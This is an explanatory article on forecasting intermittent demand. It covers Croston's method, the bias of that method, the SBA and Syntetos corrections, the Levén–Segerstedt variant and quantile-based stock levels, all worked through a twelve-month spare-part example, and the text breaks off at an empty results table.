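# Croston's method and its successors for intermittent demand, and why their point forecasts cannot be compared as distributions

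## What is intermittent demand, and what must a forecast of it tell a planner?

Intermittent demand is zero in many periods and positive in the others. Spare parts are the standard example. An aircraft part may sit on the shelf for nine months before a workshop asks for four at once. Daily sales of slow-selling shop goods follow much the same pattern. Ordinary forecasting methods handle such series badly, and in 1972 John Croston published a method designed for them, which has since become an industry standard. Croston's method and its several successors give a single estimate of mean demand per period. A planner deciding how many units to stock needs instead a level that demand will only rarely exceed.

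Such items make up 60% of the stock-keeping units (the separate items that a firm stocks and counts) in industrial organisations, according to *Are Gradient Boosting Models Suitable for Intermittent Demand Forecasting?* (2026), which names seasonal and luxury products alongside spare parts as typical cases. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* explains that many customers who each buy rarely tend to produce small, scattered sales, while a few customers who save up their needs tend to produce large ones, as when a builder buys a store's paving stones in bulk. An item that sells every week may go many days without a sale, so whether demand looks intermittent depends partly on whether the firm records sales by the day or by the week. A shop that has run out of an item also records no sales of it, however many customers wanted one, so some zeros may not reflect a lack of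 demand.

### Size, interval and demand class

Take twelve months of demand for one spare part:

0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 2, 0, 0, 4

Demand size (z) is the quantity demanded in a period with any demand. The four sizes here are 3, 5, 2 and 4, with a mean of 3.5. The inter-demand interval (p) is the number of periods from one demand to the next, counting the period of the next demand. Counted from the start of the record, the intervals are 3, 4, 2 and 3 months, so the average inter-demand interval (ADI) is 3. An item with demand in every period has an ADI of 1, the lowest possible value.

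Dividing mean size by ADI gives mean demand per month, 3.5 / 3 = 1.17, which matches the year's 14 units divided by twelve months. Some descriptions, including *Count data and intermittent demand*, count only the empty periods between demands, so each interval is one period shorter. The same division would then give 3.5 / 2 = 1.75, 50% more than the part's actual mean demand. The demand probability (π) is the chance that a given month has any demand, here 4/12 or one third. If that chance is constant, it equals 1/p.

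The squared coefficient of variation, CV², measures how much the non-zero demand sizes vary. It is their variance divided by the square of their mean. The sizes 3, 5, 2 and 4 have a variance of 1.25 and a mean of 3.5, so their CV² is 1.25 / 3.5², or about 0.10. CV² excludes the zeros and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, so a planner can use it to compare how much demand sizes vary for bolts and for engines.

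Syntetos, Boylan and Croston (2005), in *On the categorization of demand patterns*, used these two measures to sort items into four demand classes, which most later work has adopted:

| | CV² up to 0.49 | CV² above 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| **ADI up to 1.32** | smooth | erratic |
| **ADI above 1.32** | intermittent | lumpy |

With an ADI of 3 and a CV² of 0.10, the spare part falls in the intermittent class.

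"Intermittent" can mean either the broad phenomenon or one of the four classes within it. Syntetos and colleagues applied their four-class scheme to 3,000 series from the automotive industry, all of which they described as intermittent and none of which had an ADI below 1.04. They classed 1,271 as smooth, 974 as intermittent, 441 as erratic and 314 as lumpy. "Lumpy" also has two meanings. In *Count data and intermittent demand* it means that the non-zero demands are large, whereas in the four-class scheme it means that their sizes vary a good deal. An item that sells exactly ten units once every 100 weeks is lumpy in the first sense and intermittent in the second.

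Nor do the cut-offs mark a natural boundary. They come from a comparison of the expected accuracy of two forecasting methods. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, point out that nobody meant 1.32 as a definition of intermittency, and they admit every series with at least one zero. Their averages for five public data sets give an idea of the range:

| Data set | Period | Number of series | Average ADI | Average CV² |
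|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (M5) | day | 30,490 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| Online shop sales (UCI) | day | 1,191 | 10.1 | 1.2 |
| Automotive (Auto) | month | 3,000 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Car parts (Carparts) | month | 2,493 | 5.6 | 0.3 |
| Royal Air Force spare parts (RAF) | month | 5,000 | 9.8 | 0.6 |

Such summaries depend on whether they use means or medians, which items they include and how long each time period is. The average CV² of 0.6 would make the typical air force part lumpy, but *fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 0.46 for the same collection, which is just on the intermittent side. It also reports that 90% of the collection's monthly observations are zero. The Walmart figures differ even more. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) gives an ADI of only 1.81 for 250 of the Walmart series in monthly form, though the selection of items differs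 as well as the period. Its own industrial panel of 4,558 materials has a moderate ADI of 4.04 but a CV² of 2.46, far above anything in the table. Public data sets may therefore understate how much order sizes vary in some firms.

### Simple exponential smoothing

The usual starting point for forecasting a series without trend or season is simple exponential smoothing, and Croston's method uses it as a component. Write yₜ for the demand in period t and ŷₜ for the forecast of it made one period earlier. The next forecast is a weighted average of the two:

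ŷₜ₊₁ = α yₜ + (1 − α) ŷₜ

A rearrangement gives ŷₜ₊₁ = ŷₜ + α (yₜ − ŷₜ), the old forecast plus a fraction α of its latest error. The smoothing constant α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest observation. With α = 0.1, the latest month has a weight of 0.1, the month before it 0.09, the one before that 0.081, and so on. At α = 1 the forecast repeats the last observation, which forecasters call the naive forecast. A small α averages over a long past, so the forecast responds slowly to real change, while a large α makes it react more to noise. The teaching text *Exponential Smoothing Forecasting* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range in general use. For intermittent demand, Syntetos and colleagues regard 0.05 to 0.2 as realistic.

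On the spare part, smoothing produces a sawtooth forecast. With α set to 0.1 and a starting forecast of 1.17, two empty months pull the forecast down to 0.95, and the demand for 3 lifts it to 1.15. Three more empty months bring it down to 0.84, and the demand for 5 raises it to 1.25. The forecast is always at a local peak just after a demand. *Count data and intermittent demand* observes that planners typically reorder at this point, because a sale has just emptied the shelf, and so they order too much. The forecast's rises and falls also rarely match real changes in expected demand. If many independent customers each buy now and then, one purchase leaves the chance of another next month almost unchanged. If a handful of customers restock at intervals, a long gap between orders makes an order more likely, yet the forecast falls.

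### Mean, median, quantile and distribution

Exponential smoothing estimates the mean, which is one kind of point forecast, a single number for a future period. A quantile is another. The 0.9 quantile is the smallest number that demand stays at or below with a probability of at least 90%. Over the spare part's twelve months, demand was at or below 3 in ten months (83%) and at or below 4 in eleven (92%), so the 0.9 quantile of the record is 4. The median is the 0.5 quantile. It is zero for the spare part, which had no demand in eight of the twelve months, and for any item that sells in fewer than half of its periods.

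So 0, 1.17 and 4 are all defensible point forecasts for the same item. No month in the record had a demand of 1.17, or even of 1. The mean is still correct as a long-run rate, and a planner can use it to budget for a year's purchases.

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible value of future demand, so all of these numbers can be calculated from it. According to Damato and colleagues, the distribution for an intermittent series must have no negative values, a lump of probability at zero, and a long upper tail for the occasional large order. The normal distribution has none of these properties. A normal curve with the mean and variance of the spare part's twelve months would put about a quarter of its probability on demand below zero.

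Two items can have the same mean demand but very different distributions. *Count data and intermittent demand* describes one item that sells a single unit once every ten weeks and another that sells ten units once every 100 weeks. Both average 0.1 units a week, so a forecast of 0.1 is right for both and does not distinguish them. If demand is equally likely in any week, the 0.95 quantile of weekly demand is 1 for the first item and 0 for the second, which has no demand in 99% of weeks. The order reverses at the 0.995 quantile, which is 1 for the first item and 10 for the second.

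### Why the cheapest stock is a quantile

The quantile a planner needs depends on costs. The simplest setting is the newsvendor problem, named after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. The planner chooses a stock Q before seeing the demand D. Each unit left over at the end of the period costs h, the holding cost, and each unit of unmet demand costs b, the shortage cost.

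Consider adding one more unit to a stock of Q. If demand turns out to be Q or less, the extra unit stays on the shelf and costs h. If demand exceeds Q, the extra unit prevents a shortage and saves b. The expected change in cost is

h · P(D ≤ Q) − b · P(D > Q)

At low stocks this is negative, so adding units saves money. It rises as Q rises, and the planner should stop at the first Q where it is no longer negative. Since P(D > Q) = 1 − P(D ≤ Q), that is the smallest Q for which

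P(D ≤ Q) ≥ b / (b + h)

The cheapest stock level is therefore the quantile of demand at the ratio of the shortage cost to the sum of the shortage and holding costs. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives this rule for whole-number demand and for continuous demand, where the probability that the stock covers demand equals the ratio exactly.

Suppose that a missing spare part costs 9 and a leftover one costs 1. The ratio is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, and the 0.9 quantile of the twelve months is 4. Working out the average cost of each stock level, with every month treated on its own, confirms it:

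| Stock at start of month | Months in which it suffices | Average cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 10.50 |
| 1 | 67% | 8.17 |
| 2 | 75% | 5.83 |
| 3 | 83% | 4.33 |
| 4 | 92% | 3.67 |
| 5 | 100% | 3.83 |

Rounding the mean of 1.17 down to one unit would cost a planner more than twice the minimum, and rounding up to two would cost over 50% more than the minimum. If a shortage cost the same as a leftover, the ratio would be 0.5 and the planner should stock the median, which is zero. The mean gives the cheapest stock level only by coincidence. In practice, shortages usually cost much more than storage, particularly where a missing part keeps a machine idle, so the relevant quantiles are high in the tail. Twelve months of data provide little evidence about those quantiles. For any ratio above 11/12, the quantile estimated from the record is its maximum of 5, however large future orders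 may be.

### Lead time and the order-up-to level

Most stock outlasts a single period, and suppliers do not deliver at once. The lead time (L) is the number of periods between placing an order and receiving it. Planners commonly manage such items by ordering enough at each review to raise the inventory position to a fixed number, called the order-up-to level. The inventory position is the stock on hand plus stock on order, minus any demand that customers are still waiting for. According to the survey *Operational Research* (2023), this policy is optimal when demand is independent from period to period, unmet demand is backordered rather than lost, and orders have no fixed cost.

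The level has to cover more than one period's demand. With a monthly review and a lead time L of two months, an order placed at the start of January arrives at the start of March, and the next, placed at the start of February, arrives at the start of April. Stock on hand or on order after the January decision must therefore last through January, February and March, which is L + 1 months. The newsvendor argument then applies to the total demand over those months. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Networks* (2023) gives the cost-minimising level as a quantile of the sum of the next L + 1 demands, at the same ratio of costs.

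For the spare part, we assume that each future month's demand is an independent draw from the twelve recorded months. Mean demand over three months is then three times 1.17, or 3.5. The three-month 0.9 quantile cannot be found by tripling the monthly one. That would give 12, which total demand exceeds with a probability of only 0.6%, because large orders rarely arrive in all three months. Across all combinations of three months, total demand is at most 7 with a probability of 88% and at most 8 with a probability of 93%, so the order-up-to level is 8.

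## How does Croston's method work?

Exponential smoothing gives its highest forecasts just after a demand, when planners are most likely to use them. Croston thought a replenishment order was almost certain to follow a demand in the latest period (quoted in Snyder, Ord and Beaumont, *Forecasting the Intermittent Demand for Slow-Moving Items*, 2010). In *Forecasting and Stock Control for Intermittent Demands* (1972), Croston measured the error caused by this timing and proposed a replacement for exponential smoothing.

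### The forecast just after a demand

Suppose that every period has the same probability 1/p of a demand, and that the mean demand size is μ. Mean demand per period is then μ/p. In a forecast made just after a demand, the newest observation has an expected value of μ and a weight of α. The remaining weight, 1 − α, falls on the previous forecast, which has an expected value of μ/p. The expected forecast is therefore

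μα + (1 − α) μ/p = μ (α + (1 − α)/p)

For the spare part, with μ = 3.5, p = 3 and α = 0.2, this comes to 1.63 units a month, compared with a true mean of 1.17. Syntetos (2001), in *Forecasting of Intermittent Demand*, gives the error as 100α(p − 1) per cent of mean demand, which is 40% here. With the same α, the forecast for an item that sells in one month out of ten would be 180% too high.

After a month without demand, the expected forecast is (1 − α) μ/p, or 0.93 for the spare part. Over all months the high and low forecasts average exactly 1.17, so exponential smoothing has no bias overall. But as Syntetos explains, a firm that reorders whenever stock falls to a set point uses only the forecasts made after demands, which are too high on average, while a firm that reviews its stock at fixed intervals uses all of them. Even with fixed reviews, the effects on stock may not cancel out, because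 an inflated forecast leads to an order that is too large and a lower forecast the next month does not remove the surplus.

Croston also considered a constant quantity μ demanded exactly every p periods. The forecast after each demand then settles at μα / (1 − (1 − α)ᵖ), which is 1.43 for the spare part's figures, or 23% too high. The error is smaller than with random timing because a regular demand always arrives when the forecast is at its lowest. Even so, Croston found that regular demand could lead to up to double the stock needed.

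*Dancing to the Rhythm of Demand* (Van der Auweraer, van Pelt and Arts, 2026) describes a specialty chemicals maker that still forecasts intermittent demand by exponential smoothing and places its orders just after a demand.

### The update rules

Croston's remedy was to estimate separately how much customers order and how often they order. The planner keeps a smoothed demand size z, a smoothed inter-demand interval p, and a count q of the periods since the last demand, including the current one. At the end of each period:

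1. If there was no demand, leave z and p unchanged and let the count run on.
2. If there was a demand of y units, update both estimates and restart the count:
   - new z = α y + (1 − α) × old z
   - new p = α q + (1 − α) × old p
3. Forecast z/p units for the next period and for every period after it.

When demand occurs in every period, each interval is 1, so p is also 1 and the method becomes ordinary exponential smoothing. Syntetos considers this an advantage because a firm can use one method for both fast-moving and slow-moving items.

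The spare part's first demand was for 3 units in month 3, so the calculation below starts at the end of that month with z = 3, p = 3 and α = 0.2. The last column shows exponential smoothing with the same α and the same starting forecast of 1.

| Month | Demand | Interval | z | p | Croston forecast z/p | Exponential smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
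| 4 | 0 | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0 | | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3.40 | 3.20 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| 8 | 0 | | 3.40 | 3.20 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 3.12 | 2.96 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0 | | 3.12 | 2.96 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 11 | 0 | | 3.12 | 2.96 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 4 | 3 | 3.296 | 2.968 | 1.11 | 1.47 |

In month 7, for example, z becomes 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 and p becomes 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.2. The large order followed a long gap, so z and p both rise and their ratio, Croston's forecast, barely changes. After month 12 the forecast is 3.296 / 2.968 = 1.11, close to the year's average of 1.17, while the exponential smoothing forecast is 1.47.

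The forecast of 1.11 applies equally to months 13, 14 and 15, and makes 3.33 units over the three.

### What Croston assumed

Croston's analysis assumes that every period has the same probability of a demand, whatever happened before it. It also assumes that the sizes of the demands are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², and do not depend on the intervals between demands.

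If the probability of a demand in each period is a constant π, the intervals between demands follow a geometric distribution, in which an interval of k periods has probability (1 − π)ᵏ⁻¹ π. For the spare part, that is 33% for one month, 22% for two and 15% for three. The distribution is memoryless, so after five empty months, the chance of a demand next month is still one third. If π is constant, then, there is no reason to forecast more for month 15 than for month 13.

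The assumption of a constant mean is less well suited to smoothing. If the mean never changed, old demands would be as informative as new ones, and a plain average would make better use of them. Smoothing makes sense when a planner suspects that demand drifts. Statisticians still disagree about which model of demand, if any, the method fits. Syntetos nevertheless keeps the constant mean, arguing that intermittent series contain too few demands to show whether the mean is drifting.

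Syntetos recounts that in 1994 Willemain and colleagues found correlations in industrial data that violated Croston's independence assumptions. When they simulated demand with such violations, Croston's method still beat exponential smoothing, though its advantage on the industrial data was modest.

The assumption that demand is equally likely in every period is doubtful for items with few customers. At the chemical company that Van der Auweraer and colleagues studied, each item has one or a few customers, and for many items a demand becomes more likely as the time since the last one grows. Spare parts for a few machines that wear out together can behave the same way. For such items, it can be better to delay the replenishment order until the next demand is closer. Croston's forecast at least stays level between demands.

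### Starting values and smoothing constants

The method needs starting values for z and p, and these continue to influence the forecast for a long time because there are so few updates. The spare part had three demands after month 3, so the starting values still have a weight of 0.8³, or 51%, in both estimates at the end of the year. With α = 0.1 the weight would be 73%. Starting z at the year's mean size of 3.5 instead of 3 would raise the final forecast from 1.11 to 1.20, a larger change than any single demand made in the table.

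The R package tsintermittent, which Kourentzes documents in *Croston's method and variants*, offers several ways to set the method's starting values. The user can use the first demand and the first interval, use the first demand and the average interval, supply other values, or have the software calculate the values that best fit the history. For the spare part, the first two options give the same result because the first interval equals the average.

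Croston used one smoothing constant for both estimates and suggested a value between 0.1 and 0.3. In 1987 Schultz proposed separate constants, α for sizes and β for intervals, so that a planner could, for instance, react quickly to changes in order size while treating order frequency as stable. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the spare part's final forecast is 1.10 instead of 1.11.

Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, tested both choices on the 3,000 automotive series that Syntetos and colleagues had sorted into classes. Each series has 24 months, of which the last five served as the test. The test ranked four versions of Croston's method by their accumulated forecast error, so a lower average rank is better:

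| | Starting values fitted to the history | Starting values not fitted |
|---|---|---|
| **One constant** | 2.48 | 2.53 |
| **Two constants** | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Fitting the starting values helped in both rows. With fitted starting values, using a second constant improved the ranking from 2.48 to 2.45, but the gain was not statistically significant. Without them, the second constant made the ranking slightly worse. Kourentzes still recommends two, arguing that theory gives no reason for sizes and intervals to change at the same speed. The automotive items had average intervals of two months at most. For items that sell less often, the software has fewer demands from which to choose two constants, so these results only weakly support using two for such items.

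### Rao's corrections and Croston's stock rule

Croston's derivations contained mistakes, some of which Rao corrected in a short comment in 1973. The expected values given above for exponential smoothing are the corrected ones. Rao also pointed out that Croston's formula for the variance of the new forecast is only an approximation:

Var(z/p) ≈ α/(2 − α) × [ (p − 1)² μ²/p⁴ + σ²/p² ]

This measures how much the forecast fluctuates around its average, not how much demand varies. For the spare part with α = 0.2, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.29 units. Syntetos later showed that the formula is incorrect, not just approximate. One error is that it uses (p − 1)² as the variance of the intervals. For a geometric distribution that variance is p(p − 1), and using it raises the standard deviation to 0.34. Croston also assumed that the ratio z/p was unbiased, an error that Syntetos and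 Boylan found in 2001.

Croston did not expect a better forecast to set stock levels correctly by itself, and changed the rule for safety stock too. Syntetos gives the new rule as

R = z + K m

where R is the level to which the planner raises the stock after a demand, m is the smoothed average of the absolute errors in forecasting demand size, and K is a safety factor. The rule uses z alone, without dividing by p. It aims to keep enough on the shelf for one order of typical size, with a margin in case the order is large.

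For the spare part, the size forecasts missed by 2, 1.4 and 0.88 units, an average of 1.43. If the errors are normal, a K of about 1.6 covers 90% of them, and the level is 3.30 + 1.6 × 1.43 = 5.6, rounded up to six units. Only this step of the method requires normally distributed sizes. The normal distribution is a poor approximation for very variable orders. At the CV² of 2.46 in the industrial panel described earlier, it would put about 26% of its probability on negative order sizes.

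Six units is fewer than the eight needed to cover three months of demand with 90% probability. The rule provides for a single order and has no term for lead time, yet the spare part has a 26% chance of demand in two or more of any three months. For items that rarely sell, the rule leads to too much stock. An item that sells ten units once every 100 weeks would always have at least ten in stock, however little a shortage would cost. According to Syntetos, Sani proposed a different variance calculation in 1995 because Croston's rule led to excessive stock. Later researchers have mostly kept the forecast z/p and looked for other ways to turn it into a stock level.

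### The method in planning software

Several large software suppliers still offer Croston's method. SAP lists it among the algorithms in Integrated Business Planning in its training course *Using Forecast Profiles*, and Infor recommends it for spare parts on its *Intermittent* page. Infor says exponential smoothing usually leaves stock too low, whereas Croston's main complaint was that smoothing could leave far too much. Both can happen because, as Snyder and colleagues note, smoothing overestimates the mean at the moment of ordering but underestimates the variance.

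Microsoft has added the method to its demand planning software as a preview feature. According to Microsoft's *Croston's method forecasting (preview)*, users cannot select it. The software falls back on it when more than 80% of the values in a series are zero, the series has no clear seasonal pattern, and the data do not meet the conditions for a naive forecast. The spare part, with zeros in 67% of its months, would not meet the first condition. The method produces a flat forecast and no probability distribution.

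SAP and Infor also offer a "sporadic" output, which spaces the forecast demands at the average interval. For the spare part, the forecast would be about 3.3 units every third month and zero in between. This looks more like real demand than a flat line does, but the method provides no information about which months will have a demand.

A high smoothing constant can make the forecast overreact to a recent large order. The R package forecast, documented by Hyndman in *croston_model*, and SAP's HANA database library both set the constant to 0.1 by default. An SAP support note, *High forecast values for intermittent demand when using croston method*, covers forecasts that came out far above usual demand because recent large orders carried too much weight. Its keywords include "alpha equals 1". At that setting the method uses only the last demand size and the last interval. If a customer ordered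 20 of the spare part in month 14, two months after the previous demand, the forecast would jump to 10 units a month and stay there until the next order. With α = 0.2 it would rise to 2.4.

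## Why is Croston's forecast biased, and do the corrections work?

Even when demand meets all of Croston's assumptions, the forecast z/p is too high on average. Croston calculated its expected value by dividing the expected size by the expected interval, which gives the true mean demand, μ/p. But the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. Syntetos and Boylan (2001), in *On the bias of intermittent demand estimates*, found this mistake while investigating why Croston's method had improved accuracy less than expected.

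### Why short intervals raise the forecast

Suppose one demand arrives after an interval of one month and the next after an interval of five. The average interval is three months, or 1/3 ≈ 0.33 demands a month. If a planner converts each interval to a rate first and then averages the rates, the result is (1/1 + 1/5)/2 = 0.6. The short interval raises the average rate far more than the long one lowers it. In the same way, an interval estimate that is sometimes too short and sometimes too long by the same amount leads to forecasts that are too high on average.

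The effect is largest at α = 1, where the forecast is the last demand size divided by the last interval. If the intervals are geometric, with π = 1/p, the expected reciprocal of an interval is

E(1/interval) = Σ (1/k) (1 − π)ᵏ⁻¹ π = ln(p) / (p − 1)

For p = 3, this sum is 0.549. The one-month intervals contribute 0.333, the two-month intervals 0.111 and the three-month intervals 0.049. The one-month contribution already equals the correct rate of 0.333, so everything the longer intervals add is bias. Syntetos gives the example of an item with an average demand of 6 units every three periods. Its mean demand is 2 units per period, but the expected forecast is 3.3, or 65% too high.

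### The bias at ordinary smoothing constants

With a smaller α, the estimated interval is an average over several past intervals, so it fluctuates less. Here ẑ and p̂ denote the smoothed estimates of the true means μ and p. The squares of the weights on past intervals add up to α/(2 − α), so if successive intervals are independent, the variance of p̂ is α/(2 − α) times the variance of a single interval, which is p(p − 1) for a geometric distribution.

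A Taylor expansion shows how this variance affects the forecast. Close to p, the reciprocal of p̂ is approximately

1/p̂ ≈ 1/p − (p̂ − p)/p² + (p̂ − p)²/p³

On average the middle term is zero, because p̂ is as likely to err in one direction as the other in the sense that its mean is p. The last term averages to the variance of p̂ divided by p³. Croston assumed that sizes and intervals are independent, so multiplying by the mean size μ gives the expected forecast:

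E(ẑ/p̂) ≈ (μ/p) [ 1 + α/(2 − α) × (p − 1)/p ]

For the spare part with p = 3 and α = 0.2, the second term in the brackets is 0.111 × 0.667 = 0.074, so Croston's forecast is 7.4% too high on average, 1.25 units a month instead of 1.17. Halving α to 0.1 reduces the bias to 3.5%. In Syntetos's simulations, the formula was accurate to within about 0.2% of mean demand for α up to 0.2.

The bias comes only from the interval estimate, because the forecast divides by it. The size estimate ẑ is in the numerator, so its errors cancel out on average. If sizes and intervals have separate smoothing constants, the one for intervals applies to this formula and to the corrections below.

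### Two corrections

The obvious remedy is to divide Croston's forecast by the term in brackets. Syntetos worked this out and obtained a new estimator:

forecast = (1 − α/2) ẑ / (p̂ − α/2)

Syntetos also derived a simpler version for items with long intervals. If p is large, (p − 1)/p is close to 1, and the term in brackets becomes 1 + α/(2 − α), which equals 2/(2 − α). Dividing by it is the same as multiplying by 1 − α/2:

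forecast = (1 − α/2) ẑ/p̂

This is the Syntetos-Boylan approximation, or SBA. *Comments on the attribution of an intermittent demand estimator* (Syntetos and Boylan, 2006) traces it to a 1998 presentation, but it was not published in a journal until 2005, and by then some researchers had credited it to others.

Setting (p − 1)/p to 1 treats the bias as larger than it is, so SBA reduces the forecast too much. Its expected value is (μ/p)(1 − α/(2p)), which is always below the true mean. At α = 0.2 the formulas give these biases:

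| Average interval p | Croston | SBA | Syntetos's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | −10.0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | +1.9% | −8.3% | 0% |
| 1.9 | +5.3% | −5.3% | 0% |
| 3 | +7.4% | −3.3% | 0% |
| 10 | +10.0% | −1.0% | 0% |

SBA has a smaller bias than Croston's method only if p exceeds 2 − α/2, or 1.9 periods in this table. Croston's method has no bias for an item that sells in every period, but SBA still cuts the exponential smoothing forecast by 10%. This is a disadvantage for a firm that wants one method for all its items. Syntetos's estimator avoids it, because at p = 1 the factors in its numerator and denominator cancel.

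The zeros in the last column are only as accurate as the Taylor expansion. At α = 1 and p = 3, Syntetos's estimator would still be 40% too high. At ordinary values of α, the remaining error is small.

After the twelve months of demand for the spare part, Croston's forecast was 1.11. SBA multiplies this by 0.9 to give 1.00, while Syntetos's estimator gives 0.9 × 3.296 / (2.968 − 0.1) = 1.03. Both are further than Croston's forecast from the year's average of 1.17. This isn't evidence against the corrections, because bias is an average over many possible histories, and Croston's forecast happened to be low in this one, partly because the starting value for demand size was low.

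### The Levén–Segerstedt method

In 2004 Levén and Segerstedt proposed a different change to Croston's method, meant to suit both slow-moving and fast-moving items. After each demand, the planner divides its size by the interval before it and smooths the result:

new forecast = α × (size / interval) + (1 − α) × old forecast

Levén and Segerstedt thought their method would avoid Croston's bias, but it makes the bias much worse. It averages the reciprocals of the individual intervals, whereas Croston's method takes the reciprocal of the average interval. Its expected forecast is therefore μ ln(p)/(p − 1) whatever the smoothing constant. For an item with a mean demand of 1.17 per period and p = 3, the average forecast would be 1.92, and a smaller α would not reduce it.

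The method also included its own estimate of demand variance. Boylan and Syntetos (2007), in *The accuracy of a modified Croston procedure*, showed that the mean forecast was biased and that the variance estimate was based on an invalid measure of forecast accuracy.

### A simulation of all four methods

Teunter and Sani (2006), in *On the bias of Croston's forecasting method*, tested how well the formulas predict the bias. They simulated 48 demand series of 10,000 periods each, with three smoothing constants (0.1, 0.2 and 0.3), four demand probabilities and four distributions of demand size. Every method started from the correct values, so poor initial estimates could not affect the outcome. The table averages their results at α = 0.2 over the four size distributions:

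| Demand probability | Croston | SBA | Syntetos's estimator | Levén–Segerstedt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +7% | −3% | −2% | +149% |
| 0.3 | +7% | −4% | −1% | +73% |
| 0.5 | +6% | −5% | +1% | +40% |
| 0.7 | +3% | −7% | 0% | +19% |

The pattern matched the theory. The largest discrepancies were at a demand probability of 0.1, where a series contained only about 1,000 demands and chance could shift a single result by around three percentage points. The distribution of demand sizes made little difference.

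Over all 48 series, the average absolute bias was 6% for Croston's method, 5% for SBA, 1% for Syntetos's estimator and 71% for Levén–Segerstedt. By this measure, SBA barely improves on Croston's method. SBA did worst when demand was frequent and the smoothing constant was high. With a demand probability of 0.7 and α = 0.3, its forecasts were 10% to 12% too low, while Croston's were 4% to 5% too high.

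In 2006 Teunter and Sani presented the most successful formula as their own. In the published version (Teunter and Sani, 2009), they credited it to Syntetos and argued that it deserved more attention, because a biased forecast distorts calculations of lead-time demand and safety stock.

### Other patterns of arrival

All these results assume geometric intervals. More generally, the proportional bias of Croston's method is approximately

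α/(2 − α) × (variance of the intervals) / p²

so it depends on how irregular the intervals are. If demands came at perfectly regular intervals, there would be no bias.

Firms that record the exact time of each order, instead of monthly totals, need a different correction. When many customers order independently, the orders typically follow a Poisson process, and the times between them have an exponential distribution, whose variance equals its squared mean. The bias is therefore α/(2 − α), or 11.1% at α = 0.2, however often the item is ordered. Shale, Boylan and Johnston (2006), in *Forecasting for intermittent demand*, derived a correction for this case. Solis, Longo and colleagues (2014) call it the "exact" correction, in contrast to SBA.

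Syntetos, Babai and Luo (2015), in *Forecasting of Compound Erlang Demand*, argue that the correction factor of Shale and colleagues, which they give as 1 − α/(2 − α), should be SBA's 1 − α/2. At α = 0.2, these factors are 0.889 and 0.9. A forecast that is 11.1% too high does need to be multiplied by 1/1.111 = 0.9. For exponential intervals, however, the expected forecast can be calculated without a Taylor expansion, and the factor that removes the bias completely is α / (−ln(1 − α)), or 0.896. At this α, SBA's factor is closer to the exact value, but both leave a bias of less than 1%.

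The choice matters more when demand is fairly regular. Suppose a shop sells single units at random and reorders from a warehouse after every fifth sale. The intervals between the warehouse's orders then follow an Erlang distribution, whose variance is a fifth of its squared mean, and Croston's forecast is 2.2% too high. Applying SBA's usual factor of 0.9 would make it 8% too low. Syntetos and colleagues derive a factor for such demand, which here is 0.978. The spare part's intervals of 3, 4, 2 and 3 months are even more regular. If they were typical, Croston's forecast would be about 0.6% too high and SBA's about 9% too low. Four intervals are too few to tell, but if an item has one or two customers who restock on a schedule, its planner has reason to doubt that SBA will help.

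### When lower bias does not mean lower squared error

Syntetos's estimator has the smallest bias, yet Syntetos dropped it before testing the methods on real data. The reason was its expected squared error, which for a forecast one period ahead is the sum of three parts:

squared error = variance of the forecast + bias² + variance of demand

The variance of demand is the same for every method, so only the other two parts affect the comparison. For the spare part's mean size of 3.5 and variance of 1.25, with α = 0.2, Syntetos's formulas give:

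| | Variance of the forecast | Bias² | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croston, p = 3 | 0.1174 | 0.0075 | 0.1249 |
| SBA, p = 3 | 0.0951 | 0.0015 | 0.0966 |
| Syntetos's estimator, p = 3 | 0.1080 | 0 | 0.1080 |
| Croston, p = 1.2 | 0.2558 | 0.0029 | 0.2587 |
| SBA, p = 1.2 | 0.2072 | 0.0591 | 0.2663 |
| Syntetos's estimator, p = 1.2 | 0.2757 | 0 | 0.2757 |

At p = 3, SBA has the lowest sum although it is biased. Multiplying a forecast by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81, and about four fifths of SBA's gain over Croston's method comes from this lower variance, with the rest coming from the smaller bias. A factor of 0.87 would lower the sum slightly further, to 0.095, but the forecast would then be about 7% too low. A low squared error therefore doesn't prove that a method has corrected the bias well.

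At p = 1.2, SBA's bias outweighs its reduction in variance, and Croston's method has the lowest sum. The cut-offs of 1.32 and 0.49 that define the four demand classes come from this comparison. Syntetos found that SBA should have a lower squared error than Croston's method for erratic, intermittent and lumpy items. For smooth items, Croston's method usually does better. SBA also beats Syntetos's estimator if ADI is above 1.25 or CV² is above 0.48. Otherwise, Croston's method or exponential smoothing tends to beat both.

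These differences are small compared with the variance of demand, which is 3.14 for the spare part. With that variance included, replacing Croston's method with SBA reduces the squared error by only 0.9%. For a three-month total, the reduction is 2.4%, because the same forecast error recurs every month while the random variation in demand partly cancels.

Whether a planner should prefer low bias or low variance depends on how the forecast is used. Syntetos and Boylan (2010), in *On the variance of intermittent demand estimates*, consider the two equally important for stock control. Bias matters more for a budget that covers thousands of parts, because a shared bias adds up across the parts while random errors in individual forecasts largely cancel.

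On real data, the biases do not always follow the formulas. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014), in *Intermittent demand forecasting*, measured them on the automotive and Royal Air Force series, using for each method the smoothing constants that gave it the lowest squared error. The table expresses their average errors as a percentage of mean demand:

| | Croston | SBA | Syntetos's estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
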